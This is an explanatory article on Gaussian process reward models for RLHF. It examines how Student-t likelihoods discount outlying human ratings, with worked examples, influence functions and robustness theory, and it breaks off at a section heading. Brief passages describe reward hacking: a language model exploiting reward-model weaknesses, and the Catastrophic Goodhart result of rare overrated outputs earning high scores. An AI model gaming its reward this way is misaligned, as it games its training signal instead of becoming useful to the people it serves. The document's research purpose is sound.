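# Student-t likelihoods in Gaussian process reward models: do heavy tails protect against inconsistent raters?

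## Learning a reward function from human ratings with a Gaussian process

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that scores a system's outputs, such as a chatbot's replies, a robot's movements or edited photographs, by how good people find them. Engineers build reward models because people can usually recognise a good output more easily than they can write a formula for one. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind InstructGPT and later chatbots. Raters judge sample replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and an algorithm trains the language model to produce replies with high predicted scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the language model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better.

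Errors in the scores therefore matter, and some of them come from raters who get tired, misread instructions or click the wrong button. A standard statistical remedy for unreliable measurements is a noise model with heavy tails, most often Student's t distribution, which allows for occasional large errors. Whether this works for human raters depends on how a reward model turns their answers into scores. A Gaussian process is a good model for studying this because, in the simplest case, the whole calculation can be done by hand.

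### Ratings and comparisons

Raters can give a rating, which is a number for one output (say 7 out of 10), or a comparison, which is a choice of the better of two outputs. A comparison carries at most one bit of information, so a model needs many of them, but a rating depends on the rater using the scale consistently, which people do badly.

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) review the problems with ratings and comparisons. Ratings are poorly calibrated and drift over a session. Comparisons can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In their experiment, which they wrote up in 2022, 360 people steered a text summariser or a photo enhancer through one of six interfaces. People spent less time per item when they compared two outputs than when they rated one. Ou and colleagues recommended a hybrid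 in which people rank several outputs and mark the distances between them. They collected data from 635 people and kept only those who passed checks on approval history, repeat participation, consistent personal details and time spent. Failing such a check doesn't prove that someone's answers were bad, but it suggests how uneven a pool of online raters can be.

Developers of language models mostly collect comparisons. Gaussian process regression in its textbook form takes ratings, so the explanation starts there.

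### The prior, the kernel and the posterior

Write $r(x)$ for the reward of output $x$. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. To specify one, the modeller picks a mean function (usually zero) and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the rewards of two outputs before any data arrive. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

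$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the prior variance of the reward and the lengthscale $\ell$ sets how far apart two outputs must lie before the reward of one tells us little about the other. Distance here means distance between features: the speed and angle of a golf shot, for example, or the numbers with which a language model represents a piece of text.

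Next comes the likelihood, the assumed probability of a rating given the true reward. The standard assumption is $y_i = r(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, with independent Gaussian errors of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A Gaussian prior combined with a Gaussian likelihood gives a Gaussian posterior, so Bayes' rule has an exact answer. Let $K$ hold the kernel values among the rated outputs and $\mathbf{k}_*$ the kernel values between those outputs and a new one, $x_*$. For a zero prior mean, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give the posterior mean and variance of $r(x_*)$ as

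$$\mu_* = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v_* = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

Suppose two chatbot replies, A and B, are close paraphrases of each other. Ratings run up to 10 and average 6, so the model subtracts 6 from each rating. The prior variance is 1 for each reply, the covariance between them is 0.8, and the noise variance is 0.25. One rater gives A an 8, so $y = 2$. With only one rating, the matrix $K+\sigma^2 I$ is the single number $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. The posterior mean for A is $2 \times 1/1.25 = 1.6$, or 7.6 on the original scale, which is most of the way from the average to the rating. For B it is $2 \times 0.8/1.25 = 1.28$, or about 7.3, although nobody has rated B. The variance drops from 1 to 0.2 for A and to 0.49 for B. If the covariance were zero, B's mean would have stayed at 6 and its variance at 1.

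This sharing between neighbours is the main reason to use a Gaussian process when ratings are scarce. The modeller usually sets $s$, $\ell$ and $\sigma$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed ratings averaged over the reward functions in the prior.

### Likelihoods for comparisons

Comparisons need a different likelihood, and the oldest one goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Suppose a rater perceives the reward of each output with a separate Gaussian error of variance $\sigma^2$ and picks whichever looks better. The difference between the two errors has variance $2\sigma^2$, so

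$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. This is the probit likelihood. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve from the statistics of extremes), the same reasoning leads to the Bradley-Terry model,

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The link function converts a difference in reward into a probability. With $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$, an item whose reward is one unit higher wins 84% of the time under the probit link and 73% under the logistic link, though rescaling the reward removes most of that gap. Both links depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the modeller has to fix the zero point by convention.

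With either link, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the closed-form formulas for Gaussian process regression no longer apply. The prior over the pair $(r(A), r(B))$ is Gaussian, and a rating multiplies it by another Gaussian, which leaves a narrower Gaussian. The comparison "A beats B" instead multiplies the prior by a soft step, which flattens the side where B has the higher reward and leaves a lopsided distribution. For the probit link, Benavoli and Azzimonti show that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, which can be sampled. For most other links, the modeller must approximate the posterior. The Laplace approximation requires the least computation. It finds the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature there. Expectation propagation, variational inference and Monte Carlo sampling are slower or more elaborate alternatives.

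Such a model can still learn a good deal from comparisons. In the tutorial's running example, an imaginary woman named Alice compares home temperatures between 10 and 25 °C without making mistakes. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 °C, the model's predictions left it unclear whether she would prefer 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40, the model gave a probability close to 1 that she would, though she had never compared that pair.

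### Where people use these models

In an early example from robotics, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different score. The robot was not given the scores or the target locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it learned from people's choices between pairs of shots, using a probit likelihood and a Laplace approximation. After 15 comparisons, chosen to be as informative as possible, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of held-out choices. A linear reward model with questions chosen just as carefully reached 62%, as did a Gaussian process with random questions. People also scored the robot's final shot at 6.9 out of 9, against 3.4 for the linear model and 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions.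 The task put the linear model at a disadvantage, because a linear reward always peaks at the edge of the range and some targets sat in the middle. Each method's accuracy also rests on only 50 answers, five per person.

Human-in-the-loop optimisation uses the same methods. Software proposes a setting, a person judges it, and the updated model picks the next proposal. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists exoskeletons, wearable interfaces, haptic displays and design tools among the applications. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies the approach to image generation. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) use it to match a user to a language model. The kernel is defined over the language models, so a choice between two of them also shifts the estimates for similar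 ones.

In *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to people's comparisons and their ratings of how confident they felt about them. In a study of surface roughness, adding the confidence ratings improved predictions for four of five participants. The fifth gave the top confidence score on 48% of trials, so those ratings provided little information for the model.

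Most reward models for language models are neural networks rather than Gaussian processes. The usual method, which *ToolRM* (2025) follows for models that call software tools, is to take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to maximize the probability of the observed comparisons under Bradley-Terry. The resulting model gives each reply a single score with no measure of uncertainty.

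Cost is a large part of the reason. Exact Gaussian process regression on $m$ ratings takes time proportional to $m^3$ and memory proportional to $m^2$. UltraFeedback, a common training set, has about 62,000 comparisons, and a matrix with one row and one column for each would hold 3.8 billion numbers. Approximations that summarise the data through a small set of reference points bring the cost down a lot, but high-dimensional inputs remain hard. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, report that their Gaussian process baseline ran out of memory after 650 comparisons on a ten-dimensional test problem, while a neural reward model completed all 4,000. (A kernel matrix for 650 comparisons takes up only a few megabytes, so that failure probably owes more to the implementation than to the theory.)

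Their alternative keeps the neural network but treats only its last layer in a Bayesian way, which makes the reward a simple Gaussian process. If the reward is $\theta^\top z(x)$, where $z(x)$ is the network's representation of the output and the coefficients $\theta$ have a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$, then the rewards of any set of outputs are jointly Gaussian, with kernel $z(x)^\top z(x')/\lambda$. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: a Bayesian last layer, two kinds of ensemble, and random dropout of network units. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but scored below an ensemble when UltraFeedback was the training set. The choice of starting network mattered more than most of the differences between methods.

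Other recent designs put randomness elsewhere. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) makes both the representation and the last layer random. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) returns to Thurstone's model and learns a separate variance for each reply, shared across raters, that is larger when people's reactions to the reply vary more.

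### What one wild rating does

Consistent and inconsistent ratings can be compared using replies A and B from the earlier example, with the same prior and noise, but with five raters scoring A. If all five give it a 7, the posterior mean for A is 6.95. If four give it a 7 and the fifth gives it a 2, perhaps after reading the scale in reverse, the posterior mean is exactly 6, which is average, even though four of the five raters put A above average. The posterior mean for B also falls, from 6.76 to 6, although nobody has rated B.

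A Gaussian likelihood gives each rating a penalty of $e^2/2\sigma^2$, where $e$ is the residual, the observed rating minus the reward that the model assigns. With A's reward at 7, the penalty is 0 for each of the four agreeing raters and 50 for the fifth. Lowering the reward to 6 adds 2 for each of the four, 8 in all, but takes 18 off the fifth, so the model lowers it. Because the penalty grows with the square of the residual, a rating's pull on the reward grows in proportion to the residual, without limit.

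Worse, the posterior variance does not reflect the disagreement, because its formula contains only the kernel and $\sigma^2$, not the ratings. With those held fixed, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.22 both for the estimate of 6.95, when the raters all agreed, and for the estimate of 6, when they did not. A modeller who re-estimates $\sigma^2$ from the data will get a larger value, but that makes every rater look less reliable, including the four who agreed.

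*Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) illustrates the same failure on a synthetic curve. With 10% of the observations replaced by random outliers, the standard fit is far from the true curve. *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes* (2025) formally defines a posterior as robust if corrupting one observation, by however much, moves the posterior only a bounded distance. The Gaussian posterior does not meet this definition. Human rating scales are bounded, which limits the damage from any single answer, but this offers little protection when each reply has five ratings, or often only one.

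### The argument for heavy tails

A Student-t likelihood penalizes a large residual much less than a Gaussian likelihood does, so the fifth rater's 2 has less weight in the fit. The same change might protect a reward model from inconsistent raters in general, but that conclusion depends on five premises.

1. Most answers scatter around one shared reward. Residuals have to be residuals from something. If half the raters like short replies and half like long ones, neither half is in error. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that even one person can hold conflicting standards: Alice may want one temperature for exercise and another for relaxing.

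2. Bad answers stand far from that reward. The likelihood sees only the size of the residual. A bored rater who gives everything a 6 produces small residuals and keeps full weight.

3. Errors are independent from one answer to the next. The likelihood multiplies together one factor per answer, so it treats a rater who is harsh all afternoon as a run of unrelated accidents.

4. Errors are centred on the reward. If raters as a group overrate confident or lengthy replies, the centre of the data is in the wrong place, and discounting the answers far from that centre does nothing to move it back.

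5. The data reveal how heavy the tails are. The Student-t distribution has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom $\nu$, which sets how readily the model writes off a large residual. Somebody has to choose $\nu$ or estimate it, and the answers that carry most of the information about it are the extreme ones, which are rare if the first premise holds.

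## How a Student-t likelihood discounts an outlying rating

Replacing the Gaussian likelihood with a Student-t likelihood changes the penalty on each residual but not the prior or the kernel. The shape of the new penalty determines how far the fifth rater's score of 2 can lower the estimate for reply A.

### A separate noise level for every rating

With $e$ again standing for the residual, the Student-t likelihood is

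$$p(y \mid r(x)) = \frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)\sqrt{\nu\pi}\,\sigma}\left(1+\frac{e^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

The gamma functions $\Gamma$ only make the density integrate to one. The scale $\sigma$ sets the width of the central bump, and the degrees of freedom $\nu$ set how fast the tails fall. Far from the centre the density shrinks like $|e|^{-(\nu+1)}$, which is much slower than the Gaussian's $\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$. With $\nu = 4$, an error larger than $4\sigma$ turns up about once in 62 ratings. Under a Gaussian with the same $\sigma$ it turns up about once in 16,000. As $\nu$ goes to infinity the two distributions coincide. (For finite $\nu$, $\sigma$ is not the standard deviation, which at $\nu=4$ is $1.41\sigma$.)

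Statisticians were using this model for linear regression by the 1980s, and Radford Neal introduced it to Gaussian process regression in 1997. Neal worked with an equivalent description of the density, which Jylänki, Vanhatalo and Vehtari (2011), in *Robust Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood*, write as

$$y_i \mid r(x_i), V_i \sim N(r(x_i), V_i), \qquad V_i \sim \text{Inv-}\chi^2(\nu,\sigma^2).$$

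Each rating has its own noise variance $V_i$, drawn from a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, and a Gaussian error with that variance. This distribution is skewed, so most of the variances are near $\sigma^2$ and a few are far larger. Averaging over $V_i$ gives exactly the Student-t density above.

The variance $V_i$ is unobserved, but the residual is evidence about it. A rating close to the fit probably had a small variance, and a rating far from it probably had a large one, so the model gives the distant rating less weight. Under the independence premise, the model draws a new variance for each rating, so a careless answer from one rater carries no information about the reliability of that rater's next answer.

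### Weight and influence

Up to a constant, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the density, $\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log(1+e^2/\nu\sigma^2)$. Its derivative with respect to $e$ is the influence, meaning how hard the rating pulls on the fitted reward:

$$\psi(e) = \frac{(\nu+1)\,e}{\nu\sigma^2+e^2} = w(e)\,e, \qquad w(e) = \frac{\nu+1}{\nu\sigma^2+e^2}.$$

The factor $w(e)$ is the weight. For a Gaussian, the same calculation gives $\psi(e) = e/\sigma^2$, so the weight is constant at $1/\sigma^2$. The Student-t weight is also the expected value of $1/V_i$ given the residual, and *Gaussian process regression with Student-t likelihood* (Vanhatalo, Jylänki and Vehtari, 2009) uses it that way. The algorithm computes the weights from the current fit, reruns ordinary Gaussian process regression with noise variance $1/w_i$ for rating $i$, and repeats until the fit stops changing.

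A residual of exactly $\sigma$ gets the Gaussian weight, $1/\sigma^2$. Smaller residuals get slightly more, up to $(\nu+1)/(\nu\sigma^2)$ at zero, and larger ones get less. The influence is the weight times the residual, so its magnitude rises at first even though the weight falls. It peaks where $\nu\sigma^2 + e^2 = 2e^2$, which gives $|e| = \sqrt{\nu}\,\sigma$. Beyond that point the influence falls back towards zero, roughly as $(\nu+1)/e$. Statisticians call an influence with this shape redescending.

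Two older remedies limit an outlier's influence but don't reduce it toward zero. A Laplace likelihood, whose density falls as $\exp(-|e|/b)$, has a constant influence of $\pm 1/b$, so every rating has an equally strong effect, however far away it is. Huber's loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so its influence grows up to a threshold $\delta$ and then stays flat. *Bayesian X-Learner* (2026) reports that this protection reduces efficiency on Gaussian data, where Huber's estimator is about 95% as efficient as the standard one with $\delta = 1.345$ and about 79% with $\delta = 0.5$. The same paper describes Welsch's influence, $e\exp(-e^2/2c^2)$, which falls toward zero much faster than the Student-t's at large residuals because of its exponential factor.

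Robustness to an outlying rating depends more on the influence function than on how one summarises the posterior. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) shows that the robustness of posterior means and quantiles comes from the posterior itself, and that the derivative of the loss mainly controls it. Reporting the posterior median instead of the mean does not make a Gaussian model more robust, because a Gaussian's median and mean are equal.

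### Five ratings of one reply

Suppose five people rate a reply 7, 7, 8, 6 and 1. Assume a flat prior, so that the ratings alone determine the estimate, and set $\nu = 4$ and $\sigma = 1$. With a Gaussian likelihood, the estimate is the average, 5.8, which is lower than four of the five ratings.

The Student-t estimate is a weighted average whose weights depend on the estimate, so it takes a few rounds. Start at 5.8. The residual of the 1 is $-4.8$ and its weight is $5/(4+23.04) = 0.18$, while each 7 gets $5/(4+1.44) = 0.92$. The weighted average is 6.53. From there the 1 is further away and loses more weight. The next rounds give 6.73 and 6.78, and the process settles at 6.79 with these weights:

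| Rating | Residual | Weight | Share of total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.21 | 1.24 | 27% |
| 7 | 0.21 | 1.24 | 27% |
| 8 | 1.21 | 0.92 | 20% |
| 6 | −0.79 | 1.08 | 23% |
| 1 | −5.79 | 0.13 | 3% |

Without the rating of 1, both models would put the reply at 7. The bad rating therefore lowers the Gaussian model's estimate by 1.2 points and the Student-t model's by 0.2. The Student-t model also gives the 8 less weight, although nothing is wrong with that rating. The model loses efficiency because it partly discounts good ratings that happen to lie towards the edge.

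Changing only the fifth rating brings out the difference between the four influence functions. (The Huber column uses $\delta = 1.345$, and the Laplace estimate under a flat prior is the median.)

| Fifth rating | Gaussian | Huber | Laplace | Student-t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6.60 | 6.66 | 7.00 | 6.66 |
| 4 | 6.40 | 6.66 | 7.00 | 6.67 |
| 3 | 6.20 | 6.66 | 7.00 | 6.71 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.66 | 7.00 | 6.76 |
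| 1 | 5.80 | 6.66 | 7.00 | 6.79 |

As the fifth rating drops, the Gaussian estimate keeps falling, Huber's stops changing once the rating is past the threshold, and the Student-t estimate recovers. Under the Student-t, a rater who wrongly gives a 4 or a 5 therefore does more harm than one who wrongly gives a 1. The median does best in this example, but two raters happened to give exactly 7, and on Gaussian data the median is only 64% as efficient as the average.

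In a Gaussian process, discounting an outlying rating also corrects the estimates for neighbouring outputs. In the earlier example, replies A and B were close paraphrases, A had four ratings of 7 and one of 2, and the noise variance was 0.25. The Gaussian model put both replies at 6. A Student-t likelihood with $\nu = 4$ and the same $\sigma$ puts the posterior peak at 6.9 for A and 6.7 for B, close to the 6.95 and 6.76 that the Gaussian model gave when all five raters agreed. The rating of 2 lies nearly ten $\sigma$ from the fit, so it keeps 4% of the full weight.

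### How many outliers the model can reject

The theory behind this is older than its use in machine learning. Philip Dawid gave conditions in 1973 under which a posterior returns to the prior as a single observation moves off to infinity, and showed that a Student-t likelihood with a Gaussian prior meets them. Anthony O'Hagan turned the idea into a definition in 1979. A likelihood is outlier-prone of order $n$ if

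$$p(r \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n+1}) \to p(r \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \quad \text{as } y_{n+1}\to\infty.$$

So the posterior ends up where it would have been without the last rating. This is a stronger condition than the bounded effect that *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes* requires of a robust posterior, because a bounded effect can still be permanent. O'Hagan proved that the Student-t meets this definition with $n = 1$. It can also reject several outliers at once if they make up no more than half of the data, so rejecting $m$ outliers takes at least $2m$ ratings in total.

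Dawid's result has a drawback when a reply has only one rating. If that rating is extreme, the model falls back on the prior whether or not the rating was right. Suppose the prior for a reply is 6 with a variance of 1, the reply is superb, and its only rater gives it a 10. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the Gaussian model's estimate moves to 9.2, while that of the Student-t model with $\nu = 4$ moves only to 8.

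If a reply has only two ratings and they conflict, the posterior can have two equal peaks. With a flat prior, $\nu=4$ and $\sigma=1$, ratings of 7 and 1 produce peaks at about 6.2 and 1.8. A Gaussian likelihood would instead produce a single peak at 4, far from both ratings. Under the Student-t likelihood, neither peak is higher unless the prior or the ratings of neighbouring replies favour one. Jylänki and colleagues point out that in a Gaussian process the $m$-of-$2m$ rule holds only locally. The model can reject $m$ ratings in a region if at least $2m$ ratings lie nearby, where the smoothness of the prior determines what counts as nearby. A large dataset therefore doesn't help with a reply that has no other rated replies near it.

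### When the noise scale is unknown too

So far $\sigma$ has been known. In practice the modeller estimates it, which weakens the guarantee. Gagnon and Hayashi (2022), in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, proved that as the outliers move away, each one's factor in the likelihood tends to $\sigma^\nu$. This limit no longer depends on the reward, but it still grows with $\sigma$, so an outlier, however remote, shifts the posterior towards a larger noise scale. Gagnon and Hayashi call this partial rejection.

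The effect on the posterior depends on $\nu$. Gagnon and Hayashi simulated 20 points along a straight line and moved the last one upwards. As it moved towards infinity, the posterior standard deviation of the slope approached 0.072 with $\nu = 10$, compared with 0.040 when the outlier was deleted. With $\nu = 4$, it approached 0.045, compared with 0.038. With a larger $\nu$, an outlier also has to be further away before the model starts to reject it, but a smaller $\nu$ loses more information when the errors are Gaussian. Gagnon and Hayashi concluded that values around 4 are generally suitable. Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Student's T*, describe the same trade-off and argue that getting $\nu$ right matters as much as choosing a robust distribution.

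The leftover $\sigma^\nu$ also limits how many outliers the model can tolerate. With $m$ outliers among $n$ ratings, the outliers contribute $\sigma^{\nu m}$ to the likelihood, which favours a large $\sigma$. The $n-m$ good ratings contribute about $\sigma^{-(n-m)}$ when $\sigma$ is large, which favours a small one. The good ratings outweigh the outliers only if $n - m > \nu m$, so the share of outliers must be below $1/(\nu+1)$. At $\nu = 4$ that is 20%, far less than the half that O'Hagan's rule allows.

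Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, proves convergence under this condition and then shows with a test that the condition is more or less necessary. With three outliers among 20 points, above the 9% limit for $\nu = 10$, the Student-t estimate rose with the outliers much as the Gaussian one did.

The worked example has one bad rating in five, or exactly 20%, which puts it on the boundary. If the modeller estimates $\sigma$ by maximum likelihood along with the reward, $\sigma$ rises from 1 to 1.55 and the reward drops from 6.79 to 6.62. As the bad rating goes to minus infinity, the estimated reward tends to 6.59 rather than returning to 7, and $\sigma$ keeps growing. A prior that makes large values of $\sigma$ unlikely fixes this, which is why Gagnon's refined version of the condition includes the prior. For a reward model with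 only a few ratings per reply, it therefore seems wise to pool the estimate of $\sigma$ over many replies or to give $\sigma$ an informative prior.

Heavier tails would remove the problem. Gagnon recommends a density that follows the Gaussian in the middle and has log-Pareto tails, which fall off only slightly faster than $1/|e|$. With this density, the outliers have no influence in the limit, even if they make up as much as half of the data. However, the density has a kink where the two pieces join, which can slow sampling, and it lacks the Student-t's convenient description in terms of a separate variance for each rating. Gagnon adds that the Student-t with $\nu = 4$ sometimes does nearly as well.

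These theorems apply to linear regression with fixed inputs, independent errors and a prior that does not conflict with the good data. A reward model with a Bayesian last layer is a linear regression on the network's features, so Gagnon's result should apply to it as long as the features stay fixed. The result does not cover a Gaussian process with an infinite-dimensional kernel.

Outliers are harder to discount when raters score each reply on several criteria, such as accuracy and tone, because one score can be wrong while the others are fine. *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (2026) uses one weight for a whole row of outcomes. Its theorem states that the posterior mean converges to a finite limit as the row moves off to infinity, whereas with Gaussian errors it diverges linearly. For rows in which only some values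 are outlying, *Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture* (2025) shows that typical multivariate models with polynomial tails, like those of the Student-t, fail to reject the outlying values completely.

### A rating scale has no infinity

These results all let the outlier go to infinity, but ratings are bounded, which limits how far the likelihood can discount them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible residual is 4. With $\nu = 4$ and $\sigma = 1$, a rating with that residual has a weight of $5/(4+16) = 0.25$, a fifth of the full weight of 1.25. Its influence is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$, which is still 80% of the maximum, reached at a residual of 2.

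That is still a lot better than a Gaussian, whose influence at the same residual is 4. If four raters give a reply a 5 and the fifth reverses the scale and gives it a 1, the Gaussian estimate is 4.2 and the Student-t estimate is 4.79. The heavy tails therefore remove about three quarters of the error caused by the reversed rating, but on this scale they don't achieve the near-complete rejection that the limit theorems describe.

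An experiment from another field suggests that the reduction can be smaller than the formulas alone would imply. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) fitted 20 measurements with curves that rise and then level off, after raising one reading near the top by three standard deviations. Replacing the Gaussian likelihood with a Student-t likelihood at $\nu = 4$ cut the reading's effect on the estimated plateau by about a third, from 0.058 to 0.038, and its effect on the final readout by nearly half. At a residual of $3\sigma$, the Student-t influence is only 38% of the Gaussian one, which would suggest a larger cut. The curve probably moved partway towards the bad reading, which shrank the residual and restored some of the reading's weight. The same can happen in a reward model where ratings are sparse.

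How much the likelihood can discount a rating depends on the width of the scale in units of $\sigma$. If careful raters usually agree to within half a point, so that $\sigma = 0.5$, the same residual of 4 is $8\sigma$ and keeps only 6% of the full weight. If they usually differ by two points, it is $2\sigma$ and keeps half. A Student-t likelihood therefore protects best when most raters agree closely. A finer scale helps only if the raters' disagreement does not widen along with it, so the discount stays the same if the scale goes from five points to ten and everyone doubles their answers.

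A rating from 1 to 5 may not be a measurement at all. One can instead treat it as an ordered category, where a 4 is better than a 3 but by no particular amount. Welz (2024), in *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data*, argues that because categories need not have a meaningful magnitude, outliers in categorical data appear as answers that occur more or less often than the model predicts. *Robustness of Bayesian ordinal response model against outliers via divergence approach* (2023) cites a proof that maximum likelihood in ordered-category models cannot have a redescending influence, as the Student-t does, although a suitable link function can keep the influence bounded. This difficulty is greatest for comparisons, which have only two possible answers.

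### Student-t processes and heavy-tailed rewards

Two other ideas in the literature have similar names. The first is the Student-t process, which puts the heavy tails on the reward function instead of the rating errors. *Sparse Variational Student-t Processes* (2023) defines it as a distribution over functions under which any finite set of function values is jointly Student-t. In the variance description, the usual version cannot isolate one bad rating because it draws a single variance factor for the entire dataset, whereas a Student-t likelihood draws one for each rating.

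*The Elliptical Processes* (Bankestad, Sjölund and colleagues, 2020) covers a broader family of processes that includes the Student-t process. It shows that their predicted mean is identical to that of a Gaussian process with the same kernel, and only the covariance changes, by a factor that depends on the data. For reply A, with its four 7s and a 2, a Student-t process with $\nu = 4$ would keep the estimate at 6 but raise the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.75. The larger standard deviation reflects the disagreement among raters, but the estimate is not corrected for the outlying rating.

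The mean can improve anyway, because training with a different marginal likelihood changes the kernel parameters. Averaged over 100 synthetic datasets with very heavy-tailed noise, Bankestad and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.068 for their process and 0.29 for a Gaussian process, though the spread between runs was large. With lighter-tailed noise, the errors were about equal. *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (2017) also describes earlier work in which a Student-t process with noise added to the kernel surprisingly behaved much like a model with a heavy-tailed likelihood. The Student-t process takes less computation because its formulas stay exact, while a Student-t likelihood needs approximate inference, but the process isn't guaranteed to reject an individual rating.

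The second idea concerns the error in a finished reward model, meaning the gap between the score it gives an output and how good the output really is. While a language model learns to maximise the score, developers usually penalise it for straying too far from its starting point. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, the language model can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no penalty while being no more useful than before. It can do this by very rarely producing an output whose score is far too high. They also examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose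 replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a stricter measure that penalises such rare extremes more heavily.

That danger concerns over-optimisation and has little to do with how a likelihood handles raters. Assuming heavy-tailed errors in the ratings does not give the learned reward heavy-tailed errors. With a squared exponential kernel, for instance, the posterior mean is a finite sum of bounded functions, so no output can get an arbitrarily high score. The assumption also does not prevent over-optimisation, because a reward model can discount every careless rating and still be wrong about outputs unlike any that people rated.

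## Fitting the model, and what it gained on regression data

With Gaussian noise, the posterior mean and variance have exact formulas. A Student-t likelihood times a Gaussian prior is not a Gaussian or any other standard distribution, so the modeller has to approximate the posterior. Most approximations assume the posterior has a single peak, but with Student-t noise it may have several.

### When the posterior has two peaks

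A posterior has one peak if its negative logarithm curves upwards everywhere. For one rating of one reply, the curvature has two parts. A Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$ contributes $1/\tau^2$ at every point. The Student-t penalty contributes

$$W(e) = \frac{(\nu+1)(\nu\sigma^2-e^2)}{(\nu\sigma^2+e^2)^2},$$

which is positive for residuals smaller than $\sqrt{\nu}\,\sigma$ and negative for larger ones. It reaches its lowest value, $-(\nu+1)/(8\nu\sigma^2)$, at $|e| = \sqrt{3\nu}\,\sigma$. From this Vanhatalo and colleagues derived the condition under which a single peak is certain whatever the rating turns out to be:

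$$\tau^2 < \frac{8\nu\sigma^2}{\nu+1}.$$

At $\nu = 4$ the limit is $6.4\sigma^2$. Above this limit, two peaks are possible but still unlikely, because the rating has to lie at least $10.4\sigma$ from the prior mean. On a ten-point scale with $\sigma = 1$, no single rating can be that far away.

Two conflicting ratings split the posterior into separate peaks much more easily than one rating does, even when the prior is informative. Take a reply with a prior mean of 6 and a prior variance of 1, and let $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\nu = 4$. The prior variance is $4\sigma^2$, so one rating always leaves one peak. But a moderate conflict, between an 8 and a 4, produces peaks at 7 and 5, with a shallow dip at 6. A stronger conflict, between a 9 and a 3, produces only one peak, at 6, because both ratings are now far enough from the prior mean to have little influence.

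After the ratings of 8 and 4, the posterior standard deviation is 1.14, slightly more than the prior's 1, so the two ratings leave the model less certain. A Gaussian likelihood, which does not account for the disagreement, would give 0.33.

### The Laplace approximation

Vanhatalo and colleagues tried general-purpose optimisers and their reweighting loop to find the peak needed for the Laplace approximation, and the loop was the most reliable and efficient.

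The Gaussian that the approximation fits at the peak has covariance matrix $(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix with one entry $W(e_i)$ per rating. Unlike the weight in the loop, which is always positive, $W(e_i)$ is negative for an outlying rating, so such a rating widens the posterior. One rating can remove at most an eighth of the precision that a perfectly agreeing rating adds. The same Gaussian also gives an approximate marginal likelihood, which the modeller maximises to set the kernel parameters and $\sigma$.

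The method's weakness is that it describes only one peak. For the ratings of 8 and 4, it returns either 7 or 5, depending on where the loop started, with a standard deviation of 1.29. If the loop starts at exactly 6, it stays there, at the bottom of the dip between the peaks, and the formula returns a negative variance. Vanhatalo and colleagues included a safeguard for this in their software, but they report that it was never used as long as they started the optimisation with a prior that was tight compared with the likelihood.

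### Expectation propagation, variational methods and sampling

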